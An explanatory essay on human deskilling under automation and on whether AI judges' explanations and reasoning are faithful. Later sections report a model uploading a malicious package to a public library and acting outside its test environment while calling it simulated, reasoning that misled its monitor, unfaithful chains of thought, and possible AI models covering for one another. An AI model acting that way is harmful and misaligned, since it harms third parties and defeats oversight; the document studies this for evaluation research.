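The irony of automation that Mitchell and colleagues took from Lisanne Bainbridge arises because operators lose practice. Engineers automate the routine work and keep a person on hand for emergencies, but operators kept up their skills by doing that routine work. Bainbridge thought the damage might take a generation to appear. In a passage quoted by *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), she wrote that former manual operators monitored the automated systems of her day, which were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

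The same paper applies her point to penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. Testers who leave this work to AI agents may lose the expertise to step in when an agent misreads the context or an adversary manipulates it. Many AI evaluators do similar work, but the paper includes no measurements from the security field to support its argument.

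### Three ways to end up dependent

An evaluator who used to read transcripts well may get worse at it for lack of practice. A newcomer who has always worked from a scanner's flags may never learn to read transcripts. An expert may still have the skill but know nothing about a particular case, because the tool has been handling it.

Some writers use "deskilling" only for the decay of a skill that someone once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word this way and describes decay as the most visible of these problems, because people's scores fall below their own earlier ones. Decay is also the simplest to correct, at least in principle, by bringing back the practice. Newcomers have no earlier scores for comparison, so an organisation may not notice that its junior staff cannot work alone until the tool stops working or the senior staff leave.

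Psychologists call an expert who has lost track of the case *out of the loop*. Suppose an automated monitor follows a 34-hour test run and calls in a specialist at hour 30. The specialist may be excellent at judging such runs but still has to find out what the system has been doing since the day before. More training would not help much, but a good log and a few hours to read it might.

Deferring to the tool in the moment is another, separate problem, because it can stop when the tool is removed. A study showing that people do worse without a tool often cannot show which of these problems is responsible.

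### The colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres in Poland introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

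Before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Doctors call this share of patients the adenoma detection rate. It doesn't measure the share of adenomas they find, because nobody knows how many patients had one that the doctors missed. If 40% of patients had an adenoma and the doctors found one in 71% of those patients, the rate would be 28.4%. It would drop to 22.4% if the doctors then found one in only 56% of them, or if the doctors were as good as before but only 31.5% of the later patients had an adenoma.

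The patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for factors they had no record of, including how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. The doctors may have hurried this step because they had more patients.

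On days when the AI was running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the groups without it had already lost some of their skill. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection on days with and without AI.

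Other results are hard to reconcile with a serious loss of skill. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination to 0.063. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists this among the published objections, along with the small number of doctors. Detection also fell most at the centre where it had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

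The journal printed several replies. A letter by Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that doctors were reallocating skill. If a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding how to treat them. They consider this harmless unless institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In another reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried about trainees. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, as if waiting for its marks. Budzyń and two colleagues responded that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials must now determine whether the effect is real.

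A Norwegian trial has since tested this more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. That final figure was not significantly different from the first after adjusting for differences between patients.

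The Norwegian trial is better evidence than the Polish study because it was prospective and much larger. It does not rule out a modest loss, though, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the tool is gone, which would make it look more like a lapse in vigilance than a lost skill.

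*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline in examinations without AI over three years at one centre, and doctors who were already good at detection improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. On present evidence, experienced doctors have not clearly lost the ability to find adenomas by themselves. For trainees, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials and found that AI helps while it is on, but names their later performance without it as the priority for future research.

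### Newcomers who learn with the tool

The experimental evidence about learning is better. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library's concepts.

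The AI group scored 17% lower and was not significantly faster, partly because some members spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. According to Engineer's Codex, the gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that people checking AI-written code need most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seem to have depended a good deal on how developers used the assistant. Those who had it write everything averaged 39%, and those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24%. Those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and a few who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also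 covered only one session with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, so it cannot show what happens over a career.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis with similar results. Several studies in the synthesis found that generative AI improved people's work while they had access to it, but when they lost access, they did no better than others and sometimes did worse.

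*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that AI helped people judge news items, but that afterwards they were worse at recognising fake items on their own and about as good as before at recognising real ones. If an evaluator searching for rare problems showed the same pattern, they would miss more problems without raising more false alarms, so colleagues would not notice the decline.

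Organisations cannot easily notice any of this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records make it far easier to see people applying existing skills than forming new ones. An evaluation team can easily count how many transcripts it processed last month, but that count does not show whether its newest member could read one properly without the scanner.

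### Accounting and audit

Accounting researchers were studying this before AI judges existed. Arnold and Sutton proposed the *theory of technology dominance* in 1998, partly to explain why professional firms had abandoned intelligent systems that could have saved them labour. According to the theory, as summarised in *AI Use in Auditing* (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025), people rely more on a tool when the task is complex, when they know the tool well and when its approach matches their own, and less when they are expert at the task. Reliance then leads to deskilling. If that is right, novices rely on the tool most and therefore learn least, which keeps them reliant on it. A 2023 extension of the theory predicts that heavy use of less transparent systems will do more damage.

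Most of the evidence comes from older decision aids that guide auditors through a task. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite a 2011 study by Seow in which novices looked for weaknesses in a company's controls, its safeguards against error and fraud. Those who worked without the aid found more weaknesses than those who relied on it. In a 2014 study by Dowling and Leech, junior auditors using restrictive software felt that it made them better auditors because they could complete the work so easily. Researchers call this an illusion of competence, which in this case came from knowing how to operate the tool.

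Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm and linked automation to a loss of expertise and to people becoming less aware of the work the software was doing. Seethamraju and Hecimovic also cite Asatiani and colleagues, who found in 2020 that people who had done a task with a system could no longer do it by themselves when the system failed or the organisation discontinued it. This finding, from ordinary office work, is close to what Bainbridge predicted.

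Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people about AI in audit, including seven audit partners, most of them at the largest firms. The firms knew that auditors might lose skills by relying on the tools. They introduced AI for narrow tasks, trained their junior staff and generally left its use optional, although a manager who declined to use a tool had to explain why. One partner said the tools were not meant to remove auditors' "need to make decisions and judgments". The interviewees also said that once a tool can do dull work, auditors lose interest in it and then lose the expertise to do it. Other research in the same review suggests that juniors need experience of low-value tasks to use AI well on more valuable ones.

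The interviews are useful evidence of what firms intend, but they cannot show whether the precautions work, because nobody tested the auditors and partners have reason to describe their own firms as careful.

### Has anyone measured AI evaluators?

No published study appears to have measured how well people who test AI systems detect problems without a tool, both before and after they came to depend on one. The closest evidence comes from people who use AI to help them judge other kinds of work.

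Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters for *Resume-ing Control*. Most believed they still made the decisions, although AI was writing job requirements, drafting the guides for scoring interviews and summarising the candidates. Surati and colleagues concluded that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skill. But the researchers had worded their question about deskilling to make admitting it seem normal, which makes honesty easier but may also have encouraged people to agree.

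*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that clinicians using RadPlan, an AI planning tool, also felt they had become worse at planning by hand and at checking the quality of plans. One dosimetrist, a specialist who works out radiation doses, doubted that staff could relearn to work without the tool quickly enough to cope with a week-long failure. People can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities, so tests are still needed to establish whether these skills have declined.

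The online raters in Google DeepMind's study got better at judging AI output over several waves of work, so evaluators' skills don't inevitably decline. For some tasks, such as reading 481 million transcripts, evaluators have no skill to lose because people could never do them unaided. But evaluators can still lose the ability to read a single transcript well, which they need for difficult cases and for checking the scanner.

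### Losing a procedure and losing judgement

Suppose a firm's accountants let a deterministic program calculate depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of equipment, until nobody remembers how to do it by hand. If the program failed, the firm could have a bad month. But the method is in textbooks and in the program's code, so a competent accountant could relearn it and check their answers against old examples.

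Suppose an evaluation team uses an AI judge to decide whether a coding assistant's reports of its own work are misleading. After a few years, nobody on the team has judged many such reports unaided, and there is no textbook method to go back to. People learn this sort of judgement by deciding many cases and finding out where they were wrong. Inspecting how the AI judge works would not give them a rule to relearn. A scoring guide helps, but someone still has to decide whether a particular omission is misleading.

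The team has also lost its means of checking the AI judge. Arithmetic can show that the depreciation program is wrong, but showing that the judge is wrong requires people whose verdicts are reliable enough to compare with the judge's, and those people are out of practice. When they disagree with the judge, they may change their own minds to match it.

The research on forgetting also suggests that judgement is more fragile than knowledge of procedures. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review which found that unused skills fade faster when they are cognitive or demand accuracy than when they are physical. In a 2014 simulator study, airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their ability to control the aircraft better than the thinking that manual flight requires. But losing a procedure can also be serious, particularly if nobody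 has time to relearn it, as happened with the office workers who could not carry on without their system.

### Why a better checker can leave people weaker

Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a mathematical model of an organisation that uses an automated checker and also pays to keep its people skilled. Sometimes the checker becomes unavailable and people have to find the errors without it. All the figures below come from simulations, using settings they chose for illustration.

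| Automated checker | Human skill kept | Errors detected while the checker works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The unit of skill comes from the *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It measures how well a person or tool tells bad cases from sound ones, however readily they raise an alarm:

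d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.674 for 75% and −1.645 for 5%. People who detect 75% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5% have a d′ of about 2.32 (0.674 + 1.645). Someone who flags cases at random has equal detection and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

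In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add together. A d′ of 2.32 squares to about 5.4. People with no special training would supply 0.25 of that 5.4, and the remaining 5.1 or so is the skill in the first row. The least informative checker adds another 2.25 while it is working, and the most informative adds 16.

By the same formula, if an organisation with the least informative checker raised its skill from 0.48 to 5.12, it would detect about 87% of errors instead of 53%. With the most informative checker, the same increase would raise detection from 99.3% to about 99.9%. Practice costs as much as before but barely improves detection on an ordinary day, so the organisation stops paying for it.

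The managers in this simulation foresee the loss of skill, bear all the harm from missed errors and choose the policy that minimises their total losses, so complacency does not explain the decline. Over the long run they miss 8.8% of errors on average with the best checker and 15.0% with the least informative one, but they are very vulnerable when the best checker first fails. Gan and Gan note that a strategic attacker would choose that moment, which matters if the system under test might be working against its evaluators. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation bearing 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50% for one bearing all of it. An AI company probably bears only part of the harm, since much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

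The model assumes that human skill and the checker are substitutes. But some tools make expertise more valuable because experts can do more with the output, so a better tool could be a reason to train people more. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, but a learned tool can get worse without anyone noticing. Evaluators may also have to stop using a tool that still runs. If a company began to suspect that its Claude models were covering for one another, it could no longer rely on Claude to review them and would immediately need people who could do the work.

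Gan and Gan propose testing whether real organisations behave like this by giving teams a checking tool in random order and repeatedly measuring how well they detect faults without it. The study would have to be large, because a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases is too imprecise to detect the loss of skill they simulate over a single period.

### Retraining takes time

An organisation might plan to retrain its people if the tool ever fails. Gan and Gan use a simple calculation to show what is missing from that plan. Say that the work requires a skill of 1, that people lose 10% of their skill each period without practice, and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. A team that starts at exactly 1 has 0.90 after one period, then 0.81, then 0.729, and so falls short for three periods before help arrives. To still have 1 at the last of these points, it must start with

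1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

or about 37% more than the job requires. The team needs less if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if trained recruits are already on their way. The loss rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one for reading transcripts. But any evaluation team that names human review as its fallback is assuming some value for it.

### Practice minimums for pilots and reactor operators

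Aviation and nuclear power make people practise whether or not the automation is working, and Gan and Gan describe the American rules. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

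Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. In a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. This is a correlation, and keener pilots may both fly more and fly better. Still, it suggests that a long career does little to make up for a lack of recent practice.

Recommending practice without the tool achieves less if nobody records how often it happens. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government inspectors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

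Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI output: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off and recording separately how well people perform with and without it. An evaluation team could have each member grade twenty transcripts a month before seeing the scanner's verdicts. The test matters more than the quota, because someone can read twenty transcripts badly, and hours of practice are only an indirect measure of the detection rate the organisation needs.

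### Skills that people can afford to lose

Maintaining every skill would be wasteful. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots, which took over some tasks without ruining the professions that used them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the pooled evidence on earlier technologies mostly suggests people did not lose ability.

Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small or zero if something else gives enough protection in time. A second checker may still be working, outside experts may be available before the next important decision, or the decision may be able to wait. People can also lower their threshold for raising an alarm. In the simulation, when the best checker first fails, the organisation using it detects 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 50.6% at a rate of 20%. The higher rate produces four times as many false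 alarms, which may be tolerable for a week.

Each of these alternatives has a drawback for evaluators. A second AI judge may share the first one's errors. A company can postpone a model's release, and if it would actually do so, it has little need to keep people in reserve who can test the model unaided at short notice. But the evaluators described earlier had deadlines of three days or 24 hours, and the pressure to release continues when a grading tool breaks.

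A team can therefore safely forget how to format test cases or add up scores by hand. It has much less reason to give up the judgement it uses to decide whether the tool is right, because a delay does not help if nobody can use the extra time to find the errors. It might be enough for a few people to keep that judgement, provided they practise regularly, take unaided tests and are still available when the tool fails.

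## Do the tool's explanations make reliance safer?

The tool's explanations may not make up for a team's loss of its own judgement. Most AI judges will explain a mark if asked, at almost no extra cost. But unlike the detector in the FRC's imaginary audit, a real judge can give reasons that sound right and have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

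An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the tool's output, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose an AI judge gives a coding assistant's answer two out of five for clarity and writes that the answer never defines "cache". If the judge actually marks down anything short, its stated reason is plausible but unfaithful, even though the definition is missing. The evaluator can test this by adding the definition, cutting something else to keep the length the same, and asking for a new mark. If the mark doesn't change, the missing definition probably didn't cause the low mark.

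*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out several conditions for faithfulness, including that the conclusion depends on the stated steps and that the steps are complete. Completeness matters to an evaluator who wants to predict how the judge will mark the next thousand answers. An evaluator checking a single mark needs only a claim they can verify, whether or not the explanation is faithful. For example, they can look for a definition of "cache" without knowing what happened inside the judge.

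Explanations of learned tools come from three sources. A judge can write reasons for its verdict. Many models write step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Interpretability tools read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Explanations mostly make people accept more of a tool's answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. None of the styles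 significantly changed people's accuracy.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a slightly better result. With explanations, people followed 74.6% of correct advice, compared with 69.9% without them, and overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0%. The second difference could easily be due to chance. People did better overall with explanations, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

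Evaluators often have to judge a verdict they could not have reached themselves in the time available. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by asking high-school graduates to judge answers to very hard entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong.

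| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but people who saw the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw none. Seeing arguments for and against seemed to help people catch mistakes the most. However, each group had only 25 people, so each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, and a gap of seven points could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues similarly showed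 their online fact-checkers two AI-written cases for opposite verdicts. These workers did no better than unaided ones, whether the AI rater was right or wrong.

Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation showed how the AI had reached its answer. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand this in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek R1's actual reasoning. But a different model wrote the one-sided argument after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so it could not show how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer.

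### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Earlier research had also produced conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations could increase over-reliance, with a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which they seemed to help people use AI more efficiently. Jain and colleagues cite the 2023 study for the idea that over-reliance is often rational, because people accept an answer when checking it seems more trouble than it is worth. If so, an explanation should help when checking the explanation takes less effort than redoing the task.

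Suppose a grader flags 40 long transcripts for misleading reports and cites the relevant lines in each. In one transcript, it cites line 2,140, where the assistant changed an expected value from 41 to 42, and line 2,155, where the assistant announced that all the tests had passed. An evaluator who needs two minutes to check the citations for each flag can finish in 80 minutes. Suppose another grader flags the same transcripts but writes only that each report "gives a somewhat misleading impression". If reading a transcript properly takes three hours, checking those flags takes 120 hours, and the evaluator will probably accept most of them unchecked. A simple deterministic program can also confirm that a quoted line exists, but it cannot check whether an impression is accurate.

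Citing lines from the transcript helps an evaluator dismiss false alarms quickly, but it doesn't make missed problems any easier to find. When the grader finds nothing, no single line can show that the transcript is clean, so the evaluator would have to read all of it to be sure.

An experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, fits this account. People answered logic questions from the American law-school entrance test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanations corrected 47.5%. The group with explanations was right 72.5% of the time overall, more often than the AI itself and the group without explanations (48.5%). On visual puzzles that required finding the missing panel of a pattern, explanations helped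 no more than the answer alone. In one version, they raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy.

A reader can check a verbal argument against the question on the page, while checking an explanation of a visual pattern may mean solving the puzzle again. That could account for the difference, but Cohen and colleagues did not measure how long checking took, and each group had only 20 people. Ease of checking also doesn't obviously explain why explanations written by human experts helped much less with the logic questions than the AI's did.

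Showing the fact-checkers only search results and verbatim quotations gave them material they could check, and it was the only kind of help that significantly raised their overall accuracy. It stopped helping once they had more practice, perhaps because by then they could easily find the evidence themselves. Sources also help only if people look at them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people inspect the sources an AI tool offers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, but both sources and explanations made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

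### Asking a judge for its reasons

Asking an AI judge for reasons can change its verdict as well as the reader's opinion of that verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues cite several studies in which AI judges agreed more closely with human scores when they wrote out their reasoning. None of these studies tested whether the reasoning was faithful. At most they checked qualities such as coherence, which establishes only *face validity*, meaning the results look plausible.

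Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that requiring a model to explain its verdicts can also make it a worse judge. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether each program met its written requirements. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 58.5% when it also had to explain it. It stopped accepting faulty programs, but it had accepted only 2.4% of them before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became stricter, though less so, and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. A small model from Mistral became more lenient and accepted about twice as many faulty programs.

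The instructions asked for the verdict first and the explanation second. A language model writes its output in order, so the written explanation cannot have led to the verdict. Asking for an explanation evidently still changed the verdict. An evaluator who adds "explain your answer" to a judge's instructions is therefore changing the judge, and error rates measured before the change may no longer apply.

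Some explanations contradicted the verdicts they came with. When this happened, GPT-4o had mostly rejected a program and then described it as correct, while Gemini had usually accepted a program and then listed its defects. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong output. But they identified the right type of fault in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o assessed the explanations. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes on such short programs.

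Jin and Chen had more success with an explanation that a computer could check. When a judge rejected a program, it also had to supply a corrected version, and they ran both versions on tests. If the original passed and the correction changed nothing or made things worse, they overturned the rejection. On the same tasks, this cut GPT-4o's wrongful rejections from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose from zero to 1.8%. Evaluators don't have conclusive tests like these for most of what they care about, such as whether a report is misleading.

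### Does the reasoning match what drives the answer?

A chain of thought at least comes before the answer, so it could have produced the answer. Researchers often test whether it did by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark suggesting a particular answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

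*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains the problem by noting that information can get from the question to the answer through the written reasoning or by bypassing it. The reasoning may contain everything needed to reach the answer and still be a rationalisation, if the model would have given the same answer without it. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, some models also go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

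The same paper cites evidence that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. If that holds for AI judges, their reasoning deserves more trust on a hard task, such as checking whether 40 tool calls achieved the right result, than on grading a paragraph for clarity, which a strong model can probably do without writing out its reasoning.

Unfaithful reasoning can look responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which models were supposed to follow a source document but sometimes overrode it. In 65.1% of the cases it classified for one Claude model, the model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from it in the answer. When GPT-4o failed, it usually departed from the source without mentioning it. Someone reading only Claude's reasoning would see what looked like care about misinformation, and would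 need the original instruction to notice that the model had replaced the task with another one.

Evaluators cannot simply look up how faithful a given model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI each report some. Users of commercial models often cannot read the reasoning either. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead, which may introduce its own errors.

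### What Claude said it believed

When Anthropic disclosed its first three cybersecurity incidents in July 2026, it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In its chain of thought, Claude regularly called the internet simulated. In September the company corrected this, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

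Anthropic had by then tested the claim in the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It showed each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, about 1% of the total. The model could evidently recognise the signs but rarely did so during the task.

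The company also edited the record just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, then reran the model from there. When the edits added stronger signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the model had reached a live host on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route. So the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation explained its actions only partly, at best. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

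Written reasoning can still affect what a model does. In another of the incidents, an internal research model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the situation was real into the model's reasoning, the model backed off every time.

Mythos 5's reasoning misled its monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given that reasoning and about 50% when given only the instructions, actions and results. Hiding reasoning from monitors would not always help, though, because the monitor in the internal model's case would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

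### Tools that read a model's internal activity

An evaluator who distrusts what a model writes can try to examine its activations instead. Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a model trained to turn activations into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of those actions, the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It found slightly more signs of words like "perhaps" than in comparison passages.

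Anthropic calls this evidence weak. The autoencoder can *confabulate*, producing a fluent description of something that isn't there. It may also just summarise the text. In some answers, the model openly argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the autoencoder described those answers as "building a justification for continuing". That description could reflect a hidden motive, or only what the model had written.

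These tools therefore shift the problem, because they need to be validated themselves. The autoencoder is also learned, and nobody can follow how it turns activations into a paragraph. The word-comparison tool follows a formula that anyone can read, but someone still has to establish what a high score means. Researchers usually validate such tools by training a model to hide a known behaviour and then testing whether the tool helps an investigator find it. Several tools have done well, but planted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that arose on their own.

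Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's model Gemma said that a line of code picked a random number from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. The names of the code's two inputs had misled it, since it made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when they were called "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the three tools than when it just read the transcript.

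The tools usually identified both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The autoencoder's output included one for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This result is serious, especially because Karvonen helped develop one of the tools, and it held with three different predicting agents. It doesn't show that the tools are useless for finding doubts or knowledge that a model never writes down, which is closer to how Anthropic used them. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost only a dollar or two.

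The case for using these tools anyway is that, as Anthropic notes, their evidence does not depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. If a chain of thought and an autoencoder tend to go wrong for different reasons, agreement between them is stronger evidence than a second explanation from the same judge. Anthropic gives more weight to a finding when both of its tools point to the same concept, although the tools are not fully independent, because they read the same activations. It still trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because its researchers have the most experience of interpreting them, although in July that experience did not stop them from taking Claude's word for what it believed.

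## What would justify relying on a tool you cannot interpret?

An evaluator can find out how often an AI judge is wrong without knowing why. There is no ready-made standard to check the judge against, so people have to create one by reading some of the material themselves and deciding what the right verdicts are.

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts of a coding assistant's work and wants to know how often the assistant gave its user a misleading report. An AI judge reads them all and flags 600, or 6%. The real share could be higher or lower, because the judge misses some misleading reports and flags some honest ones.

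Evaluators now have official guidance to measure these errors. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises outside evaluators to validate judges and transcript scanners against human verdicts on a representative sample. The guidance builds on a draft by the US standards agency NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it sets no minimum accuracy for a judge. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do, though many of its practices also apply to AI agents.

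### Decide what counts as an error

Two people asked to mark "misleading" reports would mark different ones, so the evaluator has to define the term. The assistant might say that every test passed when two failed, leave out a test it skipped, or call a partial fix complete. In this example, the evaluator will count any report that would leave a reasonable user believing that the code works when it doesn't.

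*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends replacing open questions such as "did the agent cheat?" with a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present. It adds that a judge needs to see the agent's full instructions to tell whether the agent broke a rule.

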